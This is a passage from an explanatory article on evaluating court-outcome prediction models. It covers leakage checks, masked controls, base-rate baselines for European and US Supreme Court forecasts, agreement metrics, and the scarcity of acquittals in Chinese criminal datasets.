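A rough calculation suggests that the phrases do more than reveal results. A model that got every leaky test claim right and guessed blindly on the rest would score about 54 at best, assuming the leaky and clean claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection. The phrase-only model scored 56, and it is unlikely to have got every leaky claim right. So it probably learned something from claims in which neither student saw a giveaway, perhaps a slant too subtle for the students to mark, or the type of claim. Someone could check the assumption about outcomes against the labels that Watson and colleagues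 released.

A control with other phrases would also help, and the tribunal study has none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar check for studies that remove features to see how much they matter, which is to compare the result with removing the same share of features at random. The equivalent here would be to train on 200 unflagged phrases that are about as common as the flagged ones. If those scored 35, the flagged phrases would appear unusually informative. If they scored 54, that would mainly suggest that short summaries are so repetitive that almost any 200 phrases are enough to reach that score.

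### Removing the phrases before and after training

To test whether the trained model was using the flagged phrases, they can be deleted from the test claims without retraining it. Doing this lowered macro-F1 by 1.42 points, to 60.85. The model therefore seems to have used the phrases somewhat, but the drop is hard to interpret because the deletions also make the test claims unlike the text the model was trained on.

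Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how serious this problem can be with photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform value, the accuracy of a model trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new model trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not the lost information. The problem is probably milder for the tribunal model, because an 80-word summary already lacks most of the 5,000 phrases, so the model was trained on examples where most were missing.

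Removing the phrases before training avoids the mismatch. The retrained model scored 61.62, 0.65 points below the original. The dataset therefore contains enough other information to replace the flagged phrases almost completely, though this test does not identify that information.

The way a tester removes words also matters. Replacing each giveaway with a marker can create a new giveaway. If most markers in tribunal summaries replaced "was unfairly dismissed", for example, a retrained model could learn that a marker means the worker won. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem in image models, which can learn to predict the answer from the shape of the removed area. Phrases can also overlap. A tester who drops the feature "claimant failed to" but keeps "the claimant failed" and "failed to prove" has removed very little, so it is safer to cut the words from the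 text itself.

A crude rule is sometimes enough to remove wording that gives the answer away. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) studies systems that predict which statutes apply to a case. Some case descriptions named the statute, so the researchers masked every number. This also removed dates and sums of money, which they thought seldom mattered for that task. In a dispute over unpaid wages, the same rule would remove useful evidence.

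Another approach changes the training instead of the text. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, had a legal expert help identify information that predicted outcomes but was legally irrelevant. They then used adversarial training, which penalises a model for relying on that information. The parts of a case that the resulting models relied on more closely matched those that experts considered important, though this method also addresses only the clues someone has identified.

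The differences between the tribunal scores are small enough that chance could explain them. If they were differences in accuracy, 1.42 points would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims and 0.65 points about seven. How easily chance could produce a 16-claim difference depends on how many answers changed in total. If deleting the phrases turned 16 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, chance would be a poor explanation. If it turned 116 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, chance could easily explain the difference. McNemar's test calculates this from the cases that only one of the two runs got right. Watson and colleagues don't report such a test or error margins, so the safest summary is that removing the phrases made little difference either way.

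### Do the shortcuts suffice, or does useful signal survive?

The model did fairly well with only the flagged phrases, and almost as well as before when they were removed. Both can be true if the phrases and the rest of the text contain overlapping information. If a summary contains "claimant failed to" and also describes a weak case in other words, either part may be enough to predict a loss.

Sceptics can cite the 56.07 as evidence that published scores may require little more than spotting phrases, while optimists can cite the 61.62 as evidence that judgments remain usable after cleaning. *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* (Steffek, 2026), a talk by one of the study's authors, takes the optimistic view, concluding that "Shortcut learning can be remedied". The paper argues for both views. It also suggests that a model with good headline figures can be "mechanistically fragile" because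 it relies heavily on a few revealing phrases, but this is hard to reconcile with a loss of 1.42 points when those phrases are removed.

The optimistic reading depends on DeepSeek having found most of the leaks, and the evidence for that is weak. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories (explicit leak, implicit leak and no leak). They agreed with each other 73% of the time on whether a phrase was a leak of either kind. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate 67% of the time and with the professor 53% of the time. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases, so a reviewer who called every phrase a leak would also have matched it 67% of the time.

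Watson and colleagues reply that, for their experiments, the list needs to cover many of the strongest giveaways but can include some wrong entries. This is a fair defence of the retraining result, since mistakenly removing a few harmless phrases should only make the task harder. It is a weaker defence of the phrase-only result, because harmless phrases such as the names of claim types may have raised that score.

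Missed leaks are the bigger problem for the retraining result. The reviewers checked only ten of the 4,800 unflagged phrases. If one in ten of them leaked the outcome, 480 would have stayed in, more than twice the number of phrases removed. The researchers also ran the deletion tests only on the phrase-counting model. A language model that recognises paraphrases might pick up more of the remaining leaks.

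Deleting a list of phrases cannot undo a judge's selection of facts, and GPT-4 then selected from those facts again with the result in its input. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* notes that the summaries can omit facts that decided a case, such as how late a claim was. Some of the signal that remains after deletion may be legitimate and some may be slant, and a deletion test cannot separate them. The 61.62 is still a score for outcome classification.

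### A keyword scan and a masked control

For some benchmarks, an even easier check is to test whether a program with no model in it can find the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, ran this check on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The labels came from the courts' online registries, which record details such as the type of court and the form of each document.

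Most of the benchmark's tasks involve classifying documents by type of court, form of decision, subject area or legal provisions cited, rather than predicting verdicts. Of these five countries, only France has a task about who won or what the court ordered.

Ovcharov's keyword scan searches the first 1,500 characters of a document for the names of the possible answers. It returns the longest name it finds, or the most common answer if it finds none. In one Dutch task, the system must classify a document as either a court's ruling (*uitspraak*) or an advisory opinion by the Procurator General (*conclusie*). There are equal numbers of each, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The scan scored 96%, because the documents usually contain the right word near the top.

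A successful scan shows that the answer is available, but a model might not need it. So Ovcharov also ran a masked control, replacing the names of the possible answers, in all their grammatical forms, with a neutral marker and putting the same questions to the same nine language models. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Commonest answer | Keyword scan | Nine models | Nine models, names masked |
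|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document form | 50 | 96 | 99–100 | 52–100 |
| French court type | 33 | 84 | 99–100 | 92–100 |
| Polish judgment form | 33 | 66 | 67–74 | 57–71 |

On the Dutch task, masking cut the score of Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, from almost 100% to 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 100% to 99.9%. Across the six tasks that Ovcharov masked, Sonnet 5 had only one significant drop, of 4.2 points on Czech decisions. The other eight models each had significant drops on at least four tasks.

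Sonnet 5's result is not evidence of legal reasoning, however, because the masking left the name of the Procurator General's office in the Dutch documents, and every advisory opinion comes from that office. A model could answer correctly by noticing who wrote the document. This suggests that masking has a general weakness, since a more capable model may find clues that the tester forgot to remove. If a score stays high after masking, the model may never have needed the answer words, or it may have found other clues.

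The Polish results show that similar scores can come from different methods. The models did only slightly better than the scan when the names were visible, but masking the names cut the scan's score to 33%, while the models still scored 57–71%. An earlier version of the paper had taken the similar scores as a sign that the models were just looking up the answer. The results for French court types were similar. The scan solved 84% of the cases, but the median model lost only 1.1 points when the names were masked.

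Leakage can also hide differences between models. On the Dutch task, all nine models scored within 0.6 points of each other before masking, but their scores spanned almost 48 points after it. Someone choosing a model from the unmasked scores would have thought the choice hardly mattered. Ovcharov therefore recommends publishing masked scores for several models, along with the score of a keyword scan and the share of the most common answer.

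Some of the points lost after masking were due to answer format rather than leakage. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often answered in a paragraph when the names were masked, and the scoring program read only the first line. On the Czech task, 370 of its 666 answers were longer than one line before masking, and 447 were afterwards. An earlier version of the scoring program had also marked Czech answers wrong if they contained accents. Correcting this raised the range of scores on that task from 0.3–74.8% to 69.8–93.1%. A tester should read a sample of the answers before and after masking, because a change in format can look like a loss of ability.

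### French outcomes with the ruling removed

In the French outcome task, the models see only the facts section of a decision and must choose one of seven results. On 810 decisions, the keyword scan found no wording it could use and scored 32%, the share of decisions with the most common outcome. Seven of the nine models scored between 30% and 41%, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 27.3%. With three solved examples, the seven models did only slightly better, scoring 34–42%. The same models had identified the type of French court almost perfectly.

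Leakage is only one possible reason these figures differ from the 98.6% that Şulea and colleagues reported for the French Court of Cassation, which also issued 93% of the decisions in this task. Their system had a huge training set and only two common outcomes, while the language models had at most three examples and a more even mix of results. The facts sections are also short, with a median of 825 characters, and the Court of Cassation reviews how lower courts applied the law, so the facts may be of little help in predicting whether an appeal will succeed. To find out how much of the 98.6% came from leaked wording, someone would have to train the same system twice on the same rulings, once with the full case descriptions and once with the revealing passages removed.

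## Comparing a score with the base rate and with simple rules

A study can use only documents written before the decision and still report a score no better than a simple rule would get. Medvedeva and colleagues tested three models on the European Court of Human Rights' early case summaries, and the best one forecast 65% of the 2020 outcomes correctly. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 67.2%.

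Such a rule is a trivial baseline. It needs little or no learning, and a system has to beat its score to show any skill.

### Four baselines, from the cheapest up

The simplest baseline predicts the most common outcome for every case. Its accuracy equals that outcome's base rate in the test set, so a reader can often work it out from a paper's description of the data. Testers should choose the outcome from the training cases, since a real forecaster cannot know which outcome will be most common next year. In the European data, violations outnumbered non-violations in every training period, so a forecaster could have chosen "always violation" in advance.

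The next baseline predicts the most common outcome for each case's court or type of claim. In the UK tribunal statistics for 2011–12, for example, most claims for unauthorised deductions from wages succeeded at a hearing, and most race discrimination claims failed. Predicting success for all 8,350 of these claims would have been right 63% of the time. Predicting success for deductions claims and failure for race discrimination claims would have been right 71% of the time. A model that scored 70% on these claims would have done slightly worse than this second rule, which uses only the type of claim.

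Splitting cases this way helps only if the most common outcome differs between groups. The US Supreme Court mostly reviews decisions of the federal appeals courts, which are organised into circuits. In the 2024–25 term it reversed every case from the First, Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits and 77% of those from the Fifth, according to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025). Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* shows no circuit with more affirmances than reversals that term. A separate rule for each circuit would therefore have scored no higher than "always reverse".

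The groups also need enough cases. In 2020–21 the Court reversed only one of four decisions from state courts. A rule based on that term alone would have predicted that the Court would affirm state courts' decisions the next term, but it reversed all five.

A third baseline combines a few coded facts in a short decision tree or a simple regression. For the European Court, the obvious facts to use are the state accused and the right at issue. Medvedeva and colleagues left country names in the text they gave their models because some states are notorious for violating particular rights. Some of the models' skill may come from the country alone. Researchers could check this with the released dataset, which lists the parties.

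A simple word-count classifier, such as the European study's support vector machine (SVM), takes the most work of the four. The SVM was correct in 68% of forecasts for 2018, 67% for 2019 and 65% for 2020. Of the two language models, H-BERT scored 68%, 65% and 62% in the same years, and LEGAL-BERT scored 66%, 61% and 60%. A developer who reported only LEGAL-BERT's 61% for 2019 could say it beat "always violation", but a reader would not learn that the older, simpler SVM scored six points higher.

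### How much a model improves on the rule

A lead of five points means little over a baseline of 50% and a lot over a baseline of 94%. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of the baseline's errors that the model eliminates:

improvement = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

A perfect model scores 1, or 100%. A model that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. These are the results for the SVM on the European Court's early summaries:

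| Year | Violations in the test set | "Always violation" | SVM | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 309 of 519 | 59.5% | 68% | 21% |
| 2019 | 311 of 540 | 57.6% | 67% | 22% |
| 2020 | 342 of 509 | 67.2% | 65% | −7% |

The paper's results tables do not include the "always violation" rule, and without it the three accuracies look similar. The comparison with the rule changed in 2020 mostly because violations rose by almost ten percentage points as a share of the test set, which made the rule far harder to beat. The SVM got only a little worse. The share of violations it recognised fell from 77% in 2019 to 72% in 2020, and the share of non-violations it recognised fell from 53% to 51%.

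When there are only two outcomes, a model beats the rule of always predicting the most common one only if its precision for the rarer outcome is above 50%. The SVM and "always violation" give different answers only when the SVM predicts "no violation", so the SVM is more accurate only if more than half of those predictions are right. Its precision for non-violations was 62% in 2019, so it beat the rule, but 47% in 2020, so it did worse. Readers can make this check even if a paper never mentions the rule.

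### Could chance explain the 2020 shortfall?

A test set is a sample, and a slightly different set of cases would have produced a slightly different score. The usual estimate of the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

For 65% accuracy on 509 cases, this gives a margin of 4.1 percentage points, so the SVM's score for 2020 is compatible with an underlying accuracy of about 61% to 69%. The rule's 67.2% lies within that range, so the SVM's lower score is not evidence that it is worse than the rule. The margins for 2018 and 2019 are also about four points, but the SVM led by more than eight points in those years.

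The model and the rule faced the same cases, so a sharper comparison uses only those where they disagreed. The published recall figures imply that the SVM predicted "no violation" about 181 times in 2020. It was right in 85 of these cases, and the rule was right in the other 96. This difference is not statistically significant under McNemar's test, because a split at least that uneven would happen more than 40% of the time if each disagreement were a coin toss.

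Pooling all three years gives a steadier estimate. The SVM was right in about 1,045 of 1,568 cases (67%) and the rule in 962 (61%). Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, so the early summaries contain some information about the result. However, the SVM made only about 14% fewer errors than the rule.

The margin of error reflects only the chance involved in sampling the cases. It applies to future cases only if they resemble the tested ones, and the jump in violations between 2019 and 2020 suggests that they may not.

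### Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Cohen's kappa has the same form as the improvement formula but a different baseline. It compares a system with a guesser who makes the same number of predictions of each kind and hands them out to cases at random:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In 2020 the SVM predicted 328 violations and 181 non-violations, while the Court found 342 and 167. A random guesser with the same totals as the SVM would correctly predict a violation in 43.3% of cases (328/509 × 342/509) and a non-violation in 11.7% (181/509 × 167/509), so chance agreement is 55.0%. The SVM's accuracy was 65.0%, which gives a kappa of (65.0 − 55.0) / (100 − 55.0), or 0.22. For a rule that always predicts a violation, chance agreement equals accuracy, so kappa is 0.

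The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the predictions track the outcomes, using all four cells of the table of results. The cells for 2020, again reconstructed from the published recall, are:

| | Court found a violation | Court found none |
|---|---|---|
| SVM says violation | 246 | 82 |
| SVM says no violation | 96 | 85 |

To calculate it, multiply the two cells with correct predictions, subtract the product of the two cells with wrong ones, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

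MCC = (246 × 85 − 82 × 96) / √(328 × 181 × 342 × 167) = 0.22

Kappa and MCC are almost equal here because the SVM predicted violations about as often as the Court found them. They differ more when a system predicts an outcome much more or less often than it occurs. A rule that always gives the same answer makes the denominator of MCC zero, so its MCC is set to 0 by convention.

Always predicting the most common outcome doesn't earn a good score on either measure, so both are safer than accuracy for comparing studies. The SVM's MCC was about 0.33 for 2018, 0.30 for 2019 and 0.22 for 2020. Two forecasting studies in the survey by Medvedeva and McBride had higher MCCs, 0.37 and 0.48, but the courts and documents differ too much to attribute the gap to the models.

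A model can have a positive kappa or MCC without beating the rule of always predicting the most common outcome. In 2020 the SVM had a kappa of 0.22 and an improvement of −7%. It did better than random guessing with the same totals, which would have been right 55% of the time, but slightly worse than the rule, which was right 67% of the time.

### Why macro-F1 puts the model ahead of the rule

Macro-F1 reverses the 2020 ranking. The SVM scored 0.61, and "always violation" would have scored 0.40. The rule's F1 for violations is 0.80, because it finds all of them and two thirds of its predictions are correct. Its F1 for non-violations is zero, so the average is 0.40.

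The SVM correctly forecast 85 more non-violations than the rule did, but 96 fewer violations. Accuracy counts every case equally, so the SVM is 11 correct forecasts behind. Macro-F1 gives the two outcomes equal weight, and there were only half as many non-violations as violations. The 85 gains are 51% of the non-violations, while the 96 losses are 28% of the violations.

But 0.40 is very easy to beat. Tossing a coin for each of the 509 cases would give a macro-F1 of about 0.48, and guessing at random but predicting violations as often as they occur would give about 0.50. A paper that reports macro-F1 should therefore compare it with random guessing as well as with always predicting the most common outcome. The SVM's 0.61 also beats random guessing, but by a much smaller margin.

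Whether accuracy or macro-F1 gives the better ranking depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Medvedeva and McBride suggest that applicants might use a forecast from the early summary to decide whether to settle. An applicant who trusts a wrong forecast of "no violation" may settle a good case for too little, and one who trusts a wrong forecast of "violation" may spend years on a bad case. On the 2020 figures, the SVM is the better choice only if avoiding the second mistake is worth at least 13% more than avoiding the first, since 96 divided by 85 is 1.13. Many applicants would probably consider the first mistake worse, but a government lawyer deciding which cases to fight might not.

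### Artificially balanced test sets

Some researchers drop cases from the test set until the outcomes are equally common. The 2016 study of the European Court that reported 79% accuracy did this, so always predicting a violation would have scored 50%. Medvedeva and colleagues removed older violation cases to balance their training sets but did not balance their test sets.

Balancing a test set changes a model's accuracy even though the model stays the same. Accuracy is the average of the recall for each outcome, weighted by how common that outcome is:

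accuracy = share of violations × recall for violations + share of non-violations × recall for non-violations

Here is what the 2020 SVM would score on different mixes of cases if its recall stayed at 72% for violations and 51% for non-violations:

| Violations among the cases | SVM accuracy | Commonest-outcome rule | "Violation" forecasts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 61% | 50% | 59% |
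| 67.2% (the actual test set) | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 93% |
| 5% | 52% | 95% | 7% |

The SVM leads the rule by 11 points on a balanced test but trails it by two on the real cases from 2020. The SVM is most accurate in the third row, where it trails the rule by 20 points.

The last row roughly matches the position of someone who has yet to apply to the Court. At least 95% of the applications the Court dealt with in 2020 failed, because it dismissed most of them as inadmissible. Always guessing the most common outcome would therefore mean predicting a loss for this person, the opposite of the prediction for cases in the test set. If the SVM kept the same recall, only about one in 14 of its "violation" forecasts would be correct. In practice its recall would probably change, because many rejected applications fail on grounds such as a missed deadline, which are rare among the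 tested cases.

If the 2016 system recognised violations and non-violations equally well, it would score 79% on any mix of the two. But its lead over the rule would still fall from 29 points on the balanced set to 12 points on a caseload like that of 2020. Anyone applying a figure from a balanced test to a real caseload has to recalculate both the score and the baseline.

Researchers balance cases to see whether a model can tell the outcomes apart at all. That is a reasonable aim, but they can achieve it without discarding cases, by calculating balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each outcome) on an ordinary test set. For the SVM, balanced accuracy was about 66% in 2018, 65% in 2019 and 61% in 2020, compared with 50% for any rule that always gives the same answer.

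Balancing the training set is less of a problem, but it can lower accuracy. A model trained on equal numbers of each outcome treats them as equally likely in advance. If it estimates probabilities, the user can correct for this by converting each estimate to odds and multiplying by the odds in the real caseload. In the 2018 and 2019 test sets together, 58.5% of cases were violations, or odds of 1.41 to 1. If a balanced model gives a case a 45% chance of violation, the odds are 0.82 to 1. Multiplying by 1.41 raises them to 1.15 to 1, or about 54%, which changes the forecast from "no violation" to "violation". A correction like this might have made the SVM more accurate than the rule in 2020, so part of its shortfall may come from balancing the training set, which suits macro-F1, the researchers' main measure.

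### A simple model against lawyers at the US Supreme Court

Research on predicting US Supreme Court decisions has the longest record of comparing scores with a baseline. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model with legal experts for the term that began in October 2002. Both predicted, before oral argument, whether the Court would affirm or reverse the decision below.

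The model learned from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six facts about each case:

- the circuit the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of party bringing the appeal
- the type of party opposing it
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers coded the area of law and the direction of the ruling from the petitioner's brief, so the final opinion could not influence their coding.

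The forecast came from a set of decision trees. One tree predicted whether the Court would reach a unanimous liberal decision, and another whether it would reach a unanimous conservative one. If exactly one of them predicted unanimity, the forecast was that unanimous decision. Otherwise, nine more trees, one for each justice, predicted the individual votes, and the majority of those votes set the forecast.

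Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a justice. Each forecast cases in their own field and could read anything they liked. The model predicted 51 of 68 cases correctly (75.0%), while the experts were right in 101 of their 171 forecasts (59.1%). The experts were slightly more accurate on individual votes (67.9% against 66.7%), but they were worst at predicting Justice O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote.

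The size of the model's lead depends on how one counts the experts' forecasts. If one counts only the majority forecast in each case, the experts score between 58.8% and 65.6%, depending on how one treats seven cases where two experts made opposite forecasts and left no majority. The model's lead is then no longer statistically significant. Because of a programming error, the forecasts first posted online also did not match the model's real predictions, and the researchers had to replace them. They warn that the result might well be different for another term and another group of experts.

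*Grutter v. Bollinger*, about race in law school admissions, and *Gratz v. Bollinger*, about race in undergraduate admissions, had the same six coded facts, so the model had to give the same forecast for both. It predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse, which was wrong in *Grutter* and right in *Gratz*. Experts did better on technical questions of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, about moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

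The article doesn't report how often a rule of "always reverse" would have been right, which makes the model's 75% hard to interpret. Katz and colleagues found that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms. At that rate, the rule would have been right in about 43 of the 68 cases, more than the individual experts and eight fewer than the model. At the 2024–25 reversal rate, it would have matched the model's 51. The rule may therefore have been harder to beat than the panel of distinguished lawyers.

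### Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's null models

Katz and colleagues took up this problem directly in 2017. They used only data from before each term to forecast its cases, for every term from 1816 to 2015, and compared the results with several rules, which they called null models. Their 70.2% accuracy looks very different depending on the rule. The scores for "always reverse" and "always affirm" below follow from their totals of 11,291 reversals and 16,718 affirmances:

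| Rule | Rule's accuracy | Model's lead in points | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 40.3% | 29.9 | 50% |
| Always affirm | 59.7% | 10.5 | 26% |
| Commonest outcome of the previous ten terms | 67.5% | 2.7 | 8% |

The ten-term rule does best because the base rate has changed over time. For most of the Court's history, affirmance was more common than reversal, and reversal overtook it only in recent decades. A rule based on every past case would still predict affirmance today, and it would take decades of unanimous reversals to change that prediction. Katz and colleagues also chose ten terms with hindsight, because that length gave the rule nearly its best possible score. This makes the comparison a harder test for their own model.

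The lead of 2.7 points is small but very unlikely to be luck, because with 28,000 cases the margin of error is only about half a point. The model did better on the votes of individual justices, predicting 71.9% correctly against 66.2% for the ten-term rule, which is 17% fewer errors. The paper also tests whether the model beats a fair coin, but that adds little when a simple rule already gets two-thirds of the cases right.

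The recent terms matter more to anyone who wants to use the model now. The model comfortably beat both "always reverse" and the ten-term rule for more than a century, but its performance against them dipped after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. Katz and colleagues say that the Roberts Court appears less predictable than its immediate predecessors, and that they could not tell whether something systematic had changed. The average over two centuries hides this dip because most of the cases in it are old.

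### What "always reverse" scores now

The Court reversed 47 of the 63 decisions that Ballotpedia counted as affirmed or reversed in 2024–25, so always predicting reversal would have been right 74.6% of the time. In the terms since 2007, the reversal rate has ranged from 63% to 82%. The average is 72.1% if only cases that were affirmed or reversed are counted, as in the 74.6% figure. Ballotpedia's own average of 71.4% also includes cases that were neither. A model of today's Court advertised as 70% accurate is therefore slightly less accurate than always predicting reversal would have been over the period.

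The rule may have done worse in 2025–26. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reports that the justices found fault with circuit judges' rulings less often than in the preceding terms. But the Court issued more summary reversals, which overturn a ruling without full briefing or oral argument. Vladeck's *The Term of the Summary Reversal* counted eight before the term was over, compared with two in the previous term and none in the term before that.

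Counting summary reversals can raise the baseline by several points. Suppose the Court hears argument in 59 cases and reverses in 40, or 68%. Adding eight summary reversals brings the rate to 72%. A system that needs the full briefs or the oral argument cannot forecast those eight cases, which have neither, so testers should leave them out of both the test set and the baseline.

A single term is also a very small sample. The Court ruled in 68 cases in 2025–26, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal judicial vacancy count released for July 2026* (2026), and 75% accuracy on 68 cases has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Suppose the Court reverses in 51 of the 68, and a language model forecasts 17 affirmances and 51 reversals. At least 13 of the 17 forecast affirmances would have to be right for the model's lead over "always reverse" to be statistically significant at the 5% level,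 which would mean an overall accuracy of at least 88%. A forecaster with a smaller advantage would need several terms to demonstrate it.

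## Judging verdict prediction where almost every defendant is convicted

Always predicting a conviction in Chinese criminal courts would have been right more than 99.8% of the time, compared with about 72% for always predicting a reversal at the US Supreme Court since 2007. The conviction rule is very hard to beat, and a developer can advertise near-perfect accuracy for a system that never correctly predicts an acquittal.

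Testers therefore need to score predictions for acquitted defendants separately. The false guilty rate is the share of acquitted defendants whom the system calls guilty, and the false acquittal rate is the share of convicted defendants whom it calls not guilty. A system can get either rate to zero by giving every defendant the same answer, so neither rate means much without the other.

### How rare acquittals are

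Chinese courts acquitted 3,221 defendants from 2021 to 2025, 41.2% fewer than in the previous five years, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese courts conclude 5.23 million criminal cases in 5 years* (2025) gives the number of first-instance trials over the same period, except for its last few months. Each case has at least one defendant, so courts acquitted at most 0.06% of defendants. The real share is lower because some cases have several defendants.

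In 2025, Chinese prosecutors charged 1.404 million people and courts acquitted 294, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026). That is about one acquittal for every 4,800 people charged, or a conviction rate of 99.98% if everyone else was convicted. Courts also allowed prosecutors to withdraw charges against 1,235 people, and counting them as non-convictions lowers the rate to 99.89%. Both rates are approximate because courts judge some people the year after prosecutors charge them.

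Official statistics in other countries count different things. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports in its White Paper on Crime that 76 of the roughly 221,000 people whose judgments became final in 2020 were acquitted. Most of the 221,000 were fined, usually through a summary procedure in which a judge decides from the documents without a trial. In the US federal courts, 290 of 71,954 defendants were acquitted at trial in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the courts' administrative office. About 90% pleaded guilty, and 8% had their cases dismissed.

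| | Acquitted | Counted among | Share acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 294 | 1.404 million people charged | 0.02% |
| Japan, 2020 | 76 | About 221,000 people with final judgments, including summary fines | 0.03% |
| US federal courts, 2022 | 290 | 71,954 defendants, including guilty pleas and dismissals | 0.4% |
| US federal courts, 2022, trials only | 290 | 1,669 defendants tried | 17% |

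The last two rows describe the same 290 people. Always answering "guilty" would be right for about 91% of all federal defendants but only 83% of those who went to trial. Readers of an accuracy figure for verdict prediction should therefore check whether the test cases include guilty pleas, since a conviction is easy to predict once the plea is known.

A low acquittal rate can have more than one cause. The Supreme People's Court presents the fall in acquittals as a sign that police, prosecutors and judges are checking one another's work better. Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, note that Chinese academics and defence lawyers have been discussing the low number. *Why China's Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026), a commentary in the business outlet Caixin, treats the decline as a cause for worry. Prosecutors also drop many cases before trial.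 They received 1.75 million people for review in 2025 (Shan, 2026), many more than they charged. A prediction score cannot show which explanation is right, because either careful prosecutors or judges reluctant to acquit would produce a conviction rate close to 100%.

### Training data without acquitted defendants

Acquittals are so rare that researchers can easily lose them when they build a dataset. CAIL2018, a large Chinese dataset, contains no acquitted defendants. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the existing Chinese datasets come from published cases, all of which ended in guilty verdicts. A model trained on them learns to predict a charge, and it will predict one for any facts it is given.

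Testing a model on the CAIL2018 dataset cannot show whether it recognises not-guilty cases, because the dataset contains none. Zhang and colleagues tested DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese language model specialised in law, on a mixture of guilty and not-guilty cases. It named the right charge in 61.07% of the guilty cases and got every not-guilty case wrong. On a caseload with one acquittal per thousand defendants, getting every acquittal wrong would have lowered its accuracy only from 61.07% to 61.01%.

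*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes CAIL-I, an early attempt to fill the gap. The researchers collected decisions not to prosecute from the website of China's prosecutors. Many had nothing to do with innocence (some suspects had died, for example), so two law graduates read the decisions and kept the 462 in which the suspect was innocent. The researchers added these to CAIL2018 and put a fifth of them, about 92, in the test set.

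Five models then scored between 82.4% and 91.0% accuracy on the new collection, but those figures show little about how the models handled the 92 innocent suspects. Macro-F1 would barely reflect these cases either, because it gives every possible answer equal weight and "innocent" is one answer alongside about 200 charges. A model that missed every innocent suspect would lose only about half a point.

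The 462 dropped cases are also an imperfect substitute for acquittals. No court tried them, and the text comes from prosecutors explaining why they dropped the case. A model might learn to recognise that kind of document without learning anything about innocence.

An and colleagues also ran a more direct test. Under the theory that most Chinese criminal judges use, a crime has four elements: a person who can be held responsible, a protected interest that was harmed, the harmful conduct, and a guilty state of mind. For example, someone who picks up a dropped wallet on a bus and gets off to look for its owner has taken another person's property, but isn't guilty of theft because they don't intend to keep it. The researchers had law graduates label the sentences in the text of 685 cases by element, then deleted every sentence about one element and checked whether each model changed its answer.

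The models mostly kept their original answers when sentences were removed, and higher accuracy on this data did not come with more caution about convicting. Lawformer, the most accurate of the five, kept its answer in 92% of cases without the sentences about the responsible person, 88% without those about state of mind, and 71% without those about conduct. For BiLSTM, the least accurate, the figures were 84%, 78% and 57%.

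The test is a little unfair because readers can infer some of the deleted facts. If an account of a burglary omits the defendant's age and intent, a sensible reader will still assume that the burglar was an adult and infer intent from the burglary itself. The results for conduct are harder to excuse, because an account that omits what the defendant did gives no basis for a conviction.

### Acquittals written by a language model

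Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the shortage by inventing acquittals. They took cases from CAIL2018 and two smaller Chinese datasets, chose half at random, and had a language model rewrite the facts so that the defendant was not guilty. The rewriting followed three questions that courts in several civil-law countries ask in order:

1. Does the conduct meet the legal definition of the offence?
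2. If so, was it justified, for example by self-defence?
3. If not, can the defendant be held responsible, given their age and mental health?

The offence of illegal logging, for example, requires felling at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so the model could reduce the amount in a case to three. Five annotators repeatedly checked and corrected samples of the rewritten cases until they found no more problems.

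The researchers then trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer the three questions, using 1,120 of these cases. It scored 87% on test cases derived from CAIL2018, 68% on cases from the second dataset and 56% on the 80 cases from the third. Half of the cases in each test were acquittals, so always answering "not guilty" would have scored 50%. A version trained without the three questions scored 52.5% on the third test, barely above that baseline. Training on so many acquittals may have taught it to acquit too readily.

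Invented acquittals may also be easier to spot than real ones. In one invented case, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to prevent her from jumping off the building. He then locks her in because he fears someone might come in and hurt her. A model could learn to associate such implausible twists with acquittal, another form of shortcut learning.

### Real Korean acquittals and a defence-lawyer role

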